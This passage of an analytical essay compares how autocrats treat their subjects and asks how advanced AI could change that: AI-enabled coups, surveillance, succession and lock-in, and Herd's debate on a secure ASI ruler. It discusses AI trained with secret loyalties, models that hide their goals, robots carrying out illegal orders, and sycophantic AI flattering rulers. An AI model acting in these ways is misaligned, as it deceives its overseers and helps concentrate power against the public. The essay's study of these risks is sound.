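Obiang's police have tortured opponents, but he has killed far fewer people than Macías did. Oil does not explain the improvement, because the mass killing stopped more than a decade before the oil money arrived. Once the money came, Obiang could have paid for clinics and schools at little cost to himself, but he mostly chose not to.

### Kuwait and Qatar

Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens have done much better. They pay no income tax, they get free schooling and health care, and most of those with jobs work for the state, often at high salaries. Their rulers didn't need their taxes or, for the most part, their work.

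One explanation is that these rulers had needed other people before the oil came. Jill Crystal, in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), describes how merchants in Kuwait had financed the ruling family and so had a say in its decisions. When oil revenue freed the rulers from this dependence, they let the merchants keep their businesses and made them richer, and in return the merchants largely withdrew from politics. Ordinary citizens could also cause trouble. Qatar's ruler responded to a general strike in 1963 by jailing its leaders, but then offered land and loans to poorer Qataris.

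Sharing wealth is also cheap when there are few people to share it with. Qatar has roughly 350,000 citizens and an economy that produces about $210 billion a year. Giving each citizen $50,000 a year in cash and services would cost $17.5 billion, or about 8% of that output. Giving the same benefits to all three million residents would cost $150 billion, or about 71%.

Most of those residents are migrant workers, many of them in construction or domestic work, who have almost no chance of becoming citizens. Under the kafala sponsorship system, an employer could stop a worker from changing jobs or even leaving the country. Qatar removed most of these restrictions between 2018 and 2020, under heavy foreign criticism before it hosted the 2022 World Cup, but campaigners continued to report unpaid wages and retaliation by employers. Migrants are useful to the rulers, but employers can easily replace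 them, and the state can deport any who protest.

Citizenship doesn't guarantee protection either, because a ruler who shares wealth with citizens can save money by recognizing fewer people as citizens. Kuwait's elected parliament was long unusually assertive for the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in May 2024. Since then his government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, including many women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaitis. About 100,000 other residents, known as the Bidoon, have no recognized nationality.

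### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known statistical case that oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income, religion and other differences.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such a comparison can't show what oil did to any one country. Kuwait, for example, had a ruling family long before it had oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found that it generally did not, and in some tests higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

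Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this method assumed oil had always had the same effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and prices soared, so rulers received far more money. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change in Haber and Menaldo's own data, oil appeared to make transitions to democracy less likely from about 1980.

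Both sides can therefore agree that oil did little to prevent democracy before the 1970s, but Menaldo still disagrees about the later period. In *The Institutions Curse* (2016), he argues that governments turn to oil because they are already too weak to collect other taxes. Wright, Frantz and Geddes reached a third conclusion in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015). They compared each country with itself over time and found that oil helped autocratic regimes survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, possibly because it paid for larger armies.

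Oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. But Obiang and the emirs of Qatar have all stayed in power for decades and have treated their subjects differently, so we can't infer much from a longer reign about how a ruler will treat people.

### Russian landowners and their serfs

Just before Russia freed its serfs in 1861, private landowners held more than 20 million of them. An owner could flog serfs, sell them, decide whom they married, or send them to Siberia. From 1767 serfs could not petition the ruler against their owner. Murder remained illegal, but the authorities were slow to act when the victims were serfs. Daria Saltykova, a noblewoman near Moscow, tortured serfs to death for years before a court convicted her in 1768 of killing 38 of them.

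Cases like Saltykova's were notorious partly because they were unusual. Serfs were valuable property, so an owner who killed one lost money. Serfs owed their owner either labour on the owner's fields, often three days a week, or payments in cash or goods. An owner who relied on payments could gain by letting serfs get richer. Tracy Dennison's *The Institutional Framework of Russian Serfdom* (2011) describes one such estate, where serfs traded, borrowed money and hired workers, and the owner collected fees.

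Estates that relied on labour tended to be harsher. Steven Hoch studied one, Petrovskoe, in *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986). Its serfs were fairly well fed by the standards of European peasants, but in two years during the 1820s the estate's managers had about four in five of the adult men flogged at least once. The older men who headed households helped the managers keep order because they benefited from controlling the younger men.

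Absent owners could be easier to live under. In *Unfree Labor* (1987), Peter Kolchin compares Russian serfs with American slaves and finds that serfs generally had more control over their daily lives, partly because many nobles lived far from their estates and took little interest in them. This neglect left serfs room to farm their own plots and run their own villages.

Serfdom is weak evidence that secure power is benign, though defenders of that view sometimes cite it because most serfs were neither killed nor starved. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018), Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that emancipation in Russia raised farm productivity and improved peasants' nutrition, measured by the height of army recruits. The owners were also not fully secure. The tsars wanted serfs to survive as taxpayers and soldiers, and in the Pugachev rebellion of 1773–75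 serfs and Cossacks killed hundreds of nobles.

### When harm paid and when it didn't

Both Leopold's agents and Russian landowners profited from forced labour, but the landowners had more reason to keep their workers alive because a serf's death was a loss to his owner. An agent in the Congo lost nothing from villagers' deaths until too few were left to meet the quota, and by then he had usually gone home with his commission. The demand for people's labour therefore protected them only when the person giving the orders also stood to lose from wearing them out.

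Rulers who didn't want their subjects' labour had less reason to coerce them, and mass killing was rarer under these rulers. After Equatorial Guinea's oil boom, Obiang had little use for ordinary people and little to fear from them, and he mostly neglected them. Neglect did less damage to Russian serfs, who had land to live on, than to people who needed a hospital that only the state could afford to build.

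Gulf rulers were generous to a small group of citizens, whose benefits took up a modest share of a vast income. The low cost can't be the whole reason, because Obiang could have afforded basic services too. The Gulf rulers' families had lived among these citizens and bargained with them before the oil came, and they kept sharing the wealth after they needed the citizens less. Such ties may explain much of the difference between the Gulf rulers and Obiang, though two or three countries are too few to prove it.

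The people who fared worst were usually those the law placed outside the community, such as Congolese villagers, serfs, migrants and the Bidoon. Macías is the exception. He killed his own citizens, which brought him no income, and ruined the plantations that funded his government.

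## What AI would change in a ruler's position

Leopold, Obiang and the Gulf rulers needed their subjects less than most rulers do, but they still relied on soldiers, foreign companies or other governments. Advanced AI might replace much of this support. It could also change how much a ruler knows, how closely he can watch people, whom he has to fear and how long his policies last.

These changes would arrive at different times. During a transition, a ruler would have powerful AI but would still need some people, and rivals at home and abroad would have AI too. In a settled monopoly, one person or a small group would control all the powerful AI, and nobody could challenge them. Present-day autocracies offer some evidence about the start of a transition, but claims about a settled monopoly rest entirely on argument.

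### Ruling with fewer people

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, describes how AI could replace the people a ruler needs. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, so a leader has to win and keep their loyalty. AI systems might obey whomever their developers trained them to obey. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. Once in power, such a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him get there.

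Governments could instead train military AI to follow the law, as the Forethought report recommends. If that worked, robots might restrain a ruler better than soldiers do, since he couldn't bribe or frighten them. AI's effect on this check therefore depends on who controls the training.

So far, AI has replaced only a few kinds of worker. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that a year after buying AI, Chinese police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Chinese internet companies once relied on human censors but turned to AI as the number of users passed a billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). No state has replaced its army with AI, so that part of the argument is a forecast.

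A ruler who relied on AI would also depend on whoever supplies it. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. A ruler who can't make his own chips could lose power through foreign pressure, as Leopold lost the Congo. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that a regime can't punish disobedient AI as it punishes people, and that citizens who lose their jobs to machines may turn against the regime.

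### Income that needs no workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that income from AI would affect governments the way oil wealth does. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would lose the encompassing interest that gives most governments a reason to pay for schools and courts. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and a state still needs people to extract and guard it.

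The Intelligence Curse compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of about $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to only 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that the threat of revolt led Oman's ruler, like most Gulf monarchs, to build a welfare state. The Intelligence Curse adds that revolts would no longer threaten a ruler who had AI surveillance and armed drones. If this is right, fear of their subjects has led rulers to some generosity as well as some killing, and AI would remove that motive for either.

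This is an argument by analogy, and the cases are few. One reader objected that Norway and the Congo, which *The Intelligence Curse* also compares, differ in too many ways to show what good institutions achieve. Drago and Laine also assume that powerful organizations look after people only for profit or safety. A ruler who cared even slightly about his subjects might find them very cheap to support, but that may not be enough to make him do it. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told 80,000 Hours that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them little.

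### Advisers who don't fear the ruler

*Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) says that dictators almost always end up short of information and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. An AI adviser would not fear punishment or hope for a better job under the next ruler. It could also check some facts without asking officials. If Mao had been able to measure harvests from satellite images, local officials could not have hidden the grain shortage.

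AI might also let a ruler learn about discontent without informing his opponents, unlike a free press, which informs both. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models a dictator whose heavy repression hides his true popularity from the opposition as well as from himself. If he alone had a reliable estimate of it, he would know when he was weak without the opposition knowing.

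Current AI models are often sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced they were right, less willing to repair a quarrel, and more trusting of the model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agreeable models left people with more extreme opinions and a higher estimate of their own intelligence.

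How sycophantic a model seems depends on the test. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of several models on one test and the least sycophantic on another.

AI models flatter for a different reason than courtiers do. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that models agree with users' wrong opinions no matter how much expertise the users claim. A courtier flatters a ruler because the ruler can hurt him, so an order to speak frankly may not help. A model's flattery comes from its training, which engineers can change. But the engineers might be afraid to tell a ruler that the model he favours was flattering him.

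Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Their chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a user's initial preference than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart. A version designed to flatter more brought people together less, but still didn't drive them apart.

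Conlon and Schwardmann think that most users expect some flattery and discount it. In their experiment, AI advice narrowed the differences between people's choices less among those who used AI less often. A ruler who has heard little except praise for twenty years may have forgotten how to discount flattery. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and pleasing the user. In their model, even users who recognize the flattery learn less from the advice, and poorly informed users get the most slanted advice.

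The experiments tested ordinary people on small decisions, so their relevance to rulers is uncertain. AI would probably reduce disasters caused by false reports, but it would help less with a ruler like Mao, who was warned and punished the man who warned him.

### Watching and punishing people

The best evidence on AI and repression comes from China. Beraja and colleagues combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest with almost 3 million government contracts, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely, and tested whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police already had more AI.

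An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The same increase in AI and surveillance cameras together cut it by half or more. The first result is only marginally significant in the simplest version of the analysis, and places that buy a lot of AI may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues don't consider AI the main source of China's stability.

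Other governments are adopting similar tools. The Insider reports that Russia's surveillance system now transcribes phone calls automatically, and that the authorities match phone locations with camera footage. Russia has also shared surveillance technology with an Iranian phone company. Ordinary chatbots can also help with surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media.

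Repression can also spoil the data these systems learn from. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that frightened people hide their opinions, so AI trained on their writing learns less about what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) describes how he tested this on 10 million Chinese social media posts, using a censorship model from a Chinese company. A ruler may therefore find it easier to count tanks or grain than to learn whether people support him.

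*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes a mathematical objection to the idea of a perfect police state. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would cause anger, and ignoring the alerts would defeat the purpose. If the government makes the system less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more real threats.

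They argue that better AI can't eliminate false arrests, but cheap AI labour might greatly reduce them. If a second check were also 99% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from about 10,000 to about 100, and a third would cut it to about one. In practice, the checks would often make the same mistakes, because a joke that one system wrongly flags as seditious may also be flagged by the next. A ruler who doesn't need people's goodwill might also accept the false arrests.

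Recent protests show that current technology is far from replacing force. Surveillance did not prevent nationwide protests in China in November 2022, and cameras did not stop millions of people in Iran from protesting in January 2026. The Iranian regime still needed people who were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived by shooting protesters, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people, with help from foreign militias.

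### Rivals with AI of their own

AI would free a ruler from rivals only if those rivals couldn't get comparable systems. The Forethought report argues that people could keep one another in check if everyone had access to the strongest AI. Hadshar expects several companies and states with large AI workforces to compete, perhaps with more than one attempt to seize power.

A ruler in that position might have more to fear than Stalin did. In the past, a plotter had to recruit human accomplices, any of whom might talk. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of warning the ruler, the plot has only a 36% chance of staying secret. A plotter whose accomplices are all AI systems doesn't face this risk.

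The ruler's own AI systems might also act against him. A developer could train AI to serve the developer secretly and to build the same loyalty into the systems it helps create. Researchers have already demonstrated simple models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. Past dictators protected themselves by putting relatives in command and setting rival guards against one another. A ruler could similarly buy AI from competing suppliers, but he might never be sure that the systems were loyal.

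Greater fear would not necessarily lead to more massacres. Van der Maat argues that rulers have killed outsiders to divide the supporters of rivals inside the regime. If a rival's strength lay in computers, killing villagers would do little to weaken him, and the ruler would have more reason to attack data centres and the few people who control them. But during a transition, rivals might still have popular support. The ruler would then have the old motive for massacres, and could carry them out without human militias, using an army that never refuses orders.

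One person with a settled monopoly would have nobody left to fear, but members of a small group that shared the monopoly could still fear one another.

### Rule after death

Egorov and Sonin describe succession as a nearly unsolvable problem in personalist dictatorships, where a named heir may try to take over early. An AI system could carry out a ruler's wishes after his death without any ambition to replace him. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could give AI control of the state's armed forces and surveillance, and use digital error correction to keep its goals from changing.

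*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if it could defend itself. Written instructions can't cover every new situation, but stored copies of AI systems, or perhaps of human minds, could help settle what the original goals implied.

An AI system that kept pursuing a ruler's goals after his death would remove one of the most reliable limits on bad rulers. China changed course after Mao died, but an AI system faithful to his goals might not have allowed it. If AI instead only extended a ruler's healthy life, it might prevent the slower economic growth that economists find under ageing dictators. But a bad policy can do more harm when it is stable than when it is erratic.

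Nobody knows how likely permanent rule is. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a totalitarian regime locking itself in at below 1% over roughly the next century, but calls its calculation highly simplified. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* treats the risk as more serious, because very fast AI progress could produce many ways of preserving power in quick succession. Even without permanent rule, AI could do great harm by keeping a bad ruler's policies going for another fifty years.

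### Who would win control

Most routes to absolute power have probably favoured ruthless people, but AI might change that. Seizing power with AI could take less political manoeuvring and less desire to dominate others, and more technical skill and early insight into what AI will make possible. Whoever succeeded would then not necessarily have worse values than the average person.

One reply is that the people in a position to do this have already beaten rivals to get there, whether in politics, the military or business. The Forethought report names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A plan to give AI secret loyalties would also favour people who are good at deceiving colleagues.

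Not everyone with the chance to seize power would take it. Suppose technical skill puts ten people in a position to take over a country, and nine of them would refuse. Only the tenth could become ruler, however good the others were. Some of the nine might change their minds to stop someone worse from ruling. That motive could bring a better person to power, but it would also appeal to fanatics, who are certain of their own virtue.

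AI might also make a takeover less openly brutal. Someone who could never order soldiers to fire on a crowd might be willing to change a few lines of a robot's instructions. Successful takeovers could then become more common, and the average usurper could be less cruel than in the past. There is no direct evidence on any of this.

### How the historical findings would change

| Historical finding | Condition it depends on | Likely change under AI | The finding becomes |
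|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers who live on taxes have a reason to keep people productive | People produce the ruler's income | Machines produce more of it | Weaker |
| Rulers with few essential supporters provide fewer public goods | The ruler still has to reward somebody | The group of supporters shrinks, perhaps to nobody | Stronger in a transition, unclear in a monopoly |
| Frightened subordinates hide disasters from rulers | Information comes from people who fear punishment | AI measures some facts directly, but may flatter the ruler | Weaker for harvests, unclear for public opinion |
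| Mass killing often begins when a ruler has rivals in the elite | Rivals have supporters whom violence can divide | Rivals need fewer supporters but become harder to detect, while a monopoly removes them | Unclear in a transition, weaker in a monopoly |
| Armies massacre villagers to defeat guerrillas | Guerrillas are dangerous and hard to find | Surveillance finds individuals, and robots outmatch rebels | Weaker |
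| Revolutionary leaders who hold exclusionary ideologies start more mass killings | The leader holds such beliefs and finds people willing to kill | The beliefs may stay the same, but the leader no longer needs willing killers | Stronger |
| Individual leaders matter most where nobody can check them | No party or parliament can overrule the leader | Checks weaken and the leader can do more | Stronger |
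| Policies can improve after a bad ruler dies | Successors are free to change course | AI continues to pursue the old goals | Weaker |
| Contests for power favour ruthless people | Winning requires betrayal or violence | Technical skill matters more, but deceit may too | Unclear |

The findings in the table come from historical evidence or from theory with some evidence behind it, but most of the predicted changes come from argument. Studies of China support the claims that AI improves surveillance and reduces the need for some police. Experiments with ordinary users show that AI can flatter people and still improve their decisions. The predictions about robot armies, secret loyalties and rule after death concern systems that no ruler has yet used, and most depend on those systems doing what the ruler wanted.

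## Would a fully secure ruler become better or worse?

If one person had a secure monopoly on powerful AI, how he treated people would depend on what he wanted and how his wants changed over a very long time. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that such a ruler would probably become kinder. Herd accepts that power and cruelty have gone together throughout history, but he blames the cruelty on the struggle to get and keep power, and thinks that "secure power probably purifies".

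### Herd's argument

Herd's case rests on four premises:

- Competition for power makes people worse, and every past ruler had to compete. Even absolute monarchs could lose their thrones and see their families tortured.
- Most people wish others more good than ill.
- A ruler with superintelligent AI could make everybody rich at almost no cost to himself.
- People's characters change with their circumstances, and complete safety, with an honest and brilliant AI to consult, is the best circumstance anyone could have.

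If past rulers were cruel because they had competitors, their behavior is weak evidence of how a ruler without competitors would act. If most people have some goodwill, and such a ruler gives up almost nothing by being generous, he would probably treat people well from the start. If safety also improves character, he would treat them even better over the centuries. Herd could be right about the ruler's generosity even if wrong about his character, because a ruler could be generous without ever becoming a better person.

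Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%. He gives a 1–10% chance that the person in control would be truly horrible, which could mean permanent suffering for everyone else. He says he is very uncertain about these numbers and has found almost no other careful analysis of the question.

He would rather slow AI down than hand the world to one person. But he thinks that if many people had AI capable of inventing new weapons and building still better AI, one of them would eventually use it to attack the rest. He therefore considers a single ruler the less dangerous of two bad options.

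### The case that such a ruler would mistreat everyone

Herd developed his view in a written debate. He and his opponent exchanged about ten drafts over a month and still disagreed. The opponent thinks rulers have treated people worse the more power they had over them. The opponent's main example is Leopold, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time.

Leopold used forced labour to get rubber, and a ruler with AI would have no use for forced labour. But the early United States destroyed Native American societies even though it didn't need their labour. Herd attributes this to greed for land, which he expects abundance to satisfy. His opponent replies that a ruler with more land than he could use might still prefer other inhabitants. Such a ruler could design creatures he liked better, or keep the people he favoured and discard the rest.

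Even a well-meaning ruler could do great harm. He might force gay people into conversion therapy, or try to remake human nature as the Soviet communists did. A wise AI adviser might talk him out of such plans, but Herd's opponent doubts that a ruler would accept one. He says the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict what officials do with it. A ruler with a flattering AI could gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

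If there were several such rulers, they might compete, and those who spent the least on ordinary people would have the most left to compete with. Herd agrees that rivalry would be dangerous, which is one reason he prefers a single ruler.

Herd's opponent would rather spread AI widely. He notes that the regular famines that killed many millions of people in India under British rule stopped after independence. But independence let Indians vote out a government, which is different from giving each of them the means to build a weapon. The opponent expects defences to keep pace with weapons, so that if someone made a virus in a basement, someone else's AI could find a cure. Herd answers that defences would have to keep pace with every weapon anyone could invent.

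### Cruelty without danger

Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom. He argues that nobles exploited their serfs mostly to protect their own wealth and that sadism was rare. He says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, so his account adds no independent evidence. Historians' studies of serf estates are broadly consistent with it, though they record a great deal of flogging.

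A reader of Herd's essay objected that it merely described ordinary evil. On this view, most people who hurt others want money, sex or amusement and don't care enough about the victim to stop, while good people resist the same temptations. Finding a selfish motive for a noble's cruelty therefore doesn't make him any less evil.

This is a fair criticism of the nobles' characters, but Herd can accept it. His prediction requires only that a ruler who gained nothing from forced labour would not impose it. The objection is more damaging when a ruler wants something that machines can't produce. Herd concedes that owners' sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare. He thinks an emperor who wasn't a sadist would rather have partners who liked him. But many serf owners presumably had the same preference, and it did not protect women who couldn't refuse.

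An evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts points to the same problem. Among our ancestors, men who used power to get more mates and more food for their children left more descendants. Evolution may therefore have made power over others feel good.

Evolution may also have made rebels sincere, because a challenger who believes the old chief is corrupt is more persuasive than one who is lying. When he wins, he finds that he enjoys power and feels entitled to its rewards, though he never planned to betray his followers. This doesn't depend on his fearing anyone, so making him secure would leave the temptation in place.

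This explanation is hard to test. Hunter-gatherer bands often prevent any man from dominating the others, so our ancestors may have had few chances to evolve a taste for ruling. People can also resist the temptation to rule, as George Washington did when he gave up power. Some kings have happily left government to their officials once they had the comforts they wanted, which suggests that few people have an unlimited desire to control millions of others.

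The evidence on past rulers partly supports Herd's first premise. Rivalry within the elite preceded some mass killings, and modern monarchies, whose rulers are safer than most autocrats, use less physical violence. But in Bendahan and colleagues' game, most of the leaders with the greatest power took extra money even though their followers couldn't threaten them. Revolutionaries' beliefs also seem to have caused killing that danger alone doesn't explain. Full security would therefore remove one important cause of cruelty but leave greed and ideology.

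### Whether most people wish others well

Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others more good than harm. He thinks this describes the vast majority of people, including most psychopaths, and that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. This standard is low enough that someone who let a stranger starve to buy a yacht could still meet it, as long as he would rather the stranger lived. The students who took money in experiments could meet it too, because they wanted the money and had no wish to hurt anyone.

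The survey about hell in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is a bigger challenge to Herd's view, because between 11% and 25% of respondents, depending on the country, consistently wanted at least 1% of humanity to suffer forever. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people. A ruler could torture that many people forever and still count as basically good on Herd's definition by wishing the other 99% well. Herd acknowledges that people hold grudges against particular groups but expects the average result to be very good, which it could be even with torture on this scale.

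Whoever ended up in control might also be a worse person than most. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, partly because someone willing to seize absolute power would probably be unusually selfish or cruel. Herd, however, expects powerful people to be only modestly worse than average.

Their disagreement greatly changes the estimated risk of a horrible ruler. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent. If they are ten times as likely as anyone else to gain control, the chance that the ruler is malevolent is about 9%, near the top of Herd's range. If they are 50 times as likely, the chance is about 34%. Earlier estimates of dictators' personalities are too unreliable for us to judge which figure is closer.

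Herd thinks a small group would be safer than one person if its members couldn't gain by fighting each other. Suppose three people decide by majority vote, and each has a 10% chance of being malevolent. If those chances were independent, the risk of a malevolent majority would be only 2.8%. But people who plan a takeover choose their partners, so a ruthless leader would probably have ruthless colleagues.

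### What generosity would cost

If AI made the world economy a million times larger and the ruler gave away 0.1% of it, everyone else would share a thousand times today's output. Output is now roughly $14,000 a year per person, so each person would receive about $14 million a year.

Billionaires already give away a larger share than this. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give about $50 billion a year to charity, or 6% of that income. Forethought cites the figure as evidence that wealth doesn't make people mostly altruistic, but Herd's ruler would have to give only a sixtieth of that share. However, 6% is an average that includes billionaires who give almost nothing, and under a single ruler the whole world would depend on one person's choice.

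Whether a fully secure ruler helps others could depend on whether his other wants can be satisfied. A ruler who mainly wants comfort can enjoy only so many palaces, so if he cares even a little about others, he should eventually spend some of his money on them. But a ruler might instead want endless copies of himself, shrines to his image, or galaxies to own, and then he might never spend any on others.

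Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows how wants like these could crowd out goodwill altogether. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy devoted to their own private project at 1,000, and a galaxy full of happy strangers at 1. Acting alone, they all choose their private projects. But if they all agree to fill their galaxies with happy strangers, each person values the result at 1,000,000, a thousand times more than their private project.

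A sole ruler who owned all one million galaxies would have nobody to make this deal with. For each galaxy, his private project would be worth 1,000 to him and the alternative 1, so he would choose the project every time. He would give nothing, despite having some goodwill and more resources than anyone in history.

This result holds only if he values the millionth galaxy as much as the first. Forethought notes that people today often behave as if they set aside a fixed share of their income for each purpose. A ruler who did the same would still give something, and even a small share would make everyone rich.

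### What money leaves out

A ruler who makes people rich can still mistreat them, and doing so would cost him relatively little. If he gave away 0.1% of the enlarged economy and spent a tenth as much on dominating people he enjoyed humiliating, the spending on domination alone would be 100 times today's output. Herd's opponent argued in another discussion that charity is only one of the weak urges powerful people have. If they can easily afford to satisfy it, they can also afford to satisfy the urge to dominate others. Some people might then live in comfort while others lived under a cruel ruler.

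The ruler might also make his gifts conditional. He could offer everyone a life of luxury but outlaw their religions, or require everyone to adopt his own. A fanatic might not want people to be happy if they lived in ways he considered wrong. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that such people may regard almost every possible world as immoral, including many in which people flourish.

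A ruler could kill his old enemies on his first day in power, even if he regretted it for the next thousand years. Grudges could therefore do harm even if, as Herd suspects, people can't hold them for centuries.

He might also exclude many people from his generosity. Gulf rulers shared their oil wealth with citizens while migrant workers lived under much harsher rules, and an AI-empowered ruler could similarly favor his own nation, followers or species. Herd lists the mistreatment of conscious AI systems, if any exist, as a mistake that a decent ruler might never correct.

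Herd expects a basically good ruler to leave people free to think and speak, because controlling their minds is so obviously evil. Yet he also considers a ruler who has his AI make everyone think highly of him, and says this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". But Herd's argument relies on criticism to improve the ruler's character, and people whom an AI had made to admire the ruler would no longer criticize him.

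### Centuries of reflection

Herd expects a ruler's initial values to matter less than what he learns over centuries of reflecting in safety. People will call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he will probably ask his AI whether they have a point. He could order it to flatter him, but he would remember giving the order. Herd thinks most people would eventually want others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty for their own projects. The ruler might make everyone celebrate a weekly holiday in his honour, but he would rather be remembered as a hero than a villain if both were equally easy.

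One reply is that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives only after something has gone wrong and entertainment and shopping have failed to fix it. An AI could supply a ruler with better distractions forever, so he might never reach that point. If a three-year-old got whatever he asked for and faced difficulties only when he requested them, we wouldn't expect him to grow into a wise adult. An adult with the same powers might not grow wiser either.

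Unlimited time also doesn't guarantee that a ruler will reflect before he does something irreversible. Suppose he has a 1% chance each year of asking his AI to help him seriously rethink his values. Over 500 years, the chance that he asks at least once is more than 99%. But suppose he also has a 4% chance each year of altering his own mind in some way that ends his interest in the question, perhaps by removing his capacity for doubt. The chance that he reflects first is then only about 20%, however long he lives.

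His AI could influence which change came first. A model trained to favor consistency might point out contradictions in his beliefs and encourage him to resolve them. Another could just as easily persuade him that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian, a Scientologist or a follower of some new ideology it had designed for him. His conclusions might then depend more on how engineers trained the AI than on human nature.

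Even honest reflection might not lead where Herd expects. Forethought compares moral reflection to a long walk, in which two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after 100 miles. People may also refuse to accept where their own reflection leads. Many would find their future selves' values alien, and others would let an adviser question their methods but not their basic beliefs, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook.

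Herd finds it hard to imagine a ruler settling forever for something as dull as a universe of suburbs. A critic compared this to a Christian who can't imagine anyone living forever without trying to worship God. We all tend to think that people would come to agree with us if they thought long enough.

Fanatics are the hardest case for Herd's view because they are already certain. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people's values might remain incompatible with a very good future even after careful reflection. Herd agrees that some people would never improve, so he still sees a substantial risk of a horrible outcome.

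A ruler might also be secure without feeling secure. Many people in rich countries are physically safe but worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd replies that embarrassment is far milder than the fear that rivals will torture your family, and that the easiest way to earn people's good opinion is to give them what they want. Althaus agrees that contests for status, in which one person can rise only if another falls, could become more common as scarcity declines. A ruler who enjoyed being above everyone else would have a reason to keep others down, no matter how rich they were.

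Herd's fallback argument is that a ruler's values don't have to improve, because ordinary goodwill combined with an extremely capable AI would already produce good results. This answers most of the doubts about reflection, but relying on it means giving up the claim that power purifies. It also depends more on the ruler having goodwill towards everybody when he takes control.

Herd also concedes in a footnote to his essay that leaders tend to collect flatterers, persist with bad decisions, and avoid people who ask them painful questions. They may therefore tell their AI to flatter them too. He is unsure what would happen over centuries, but he expects these habits to slow a ruler's moral growth in the early years, which matter most to anyone alive when the ruler takes over.

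### Observations that would favour each side

Nobody can observe a perfectly secure ruler, but researchers could test parts of the argument on people who are unusually safe, rich or powerful.

| What to observe | Result that would favour Herd | Result that would favour his critics |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers whose main rivals die or flee for reasons unrelated to the rulers' own conduct | They soon treat powerless groups better | They treat those groups the same or worse |
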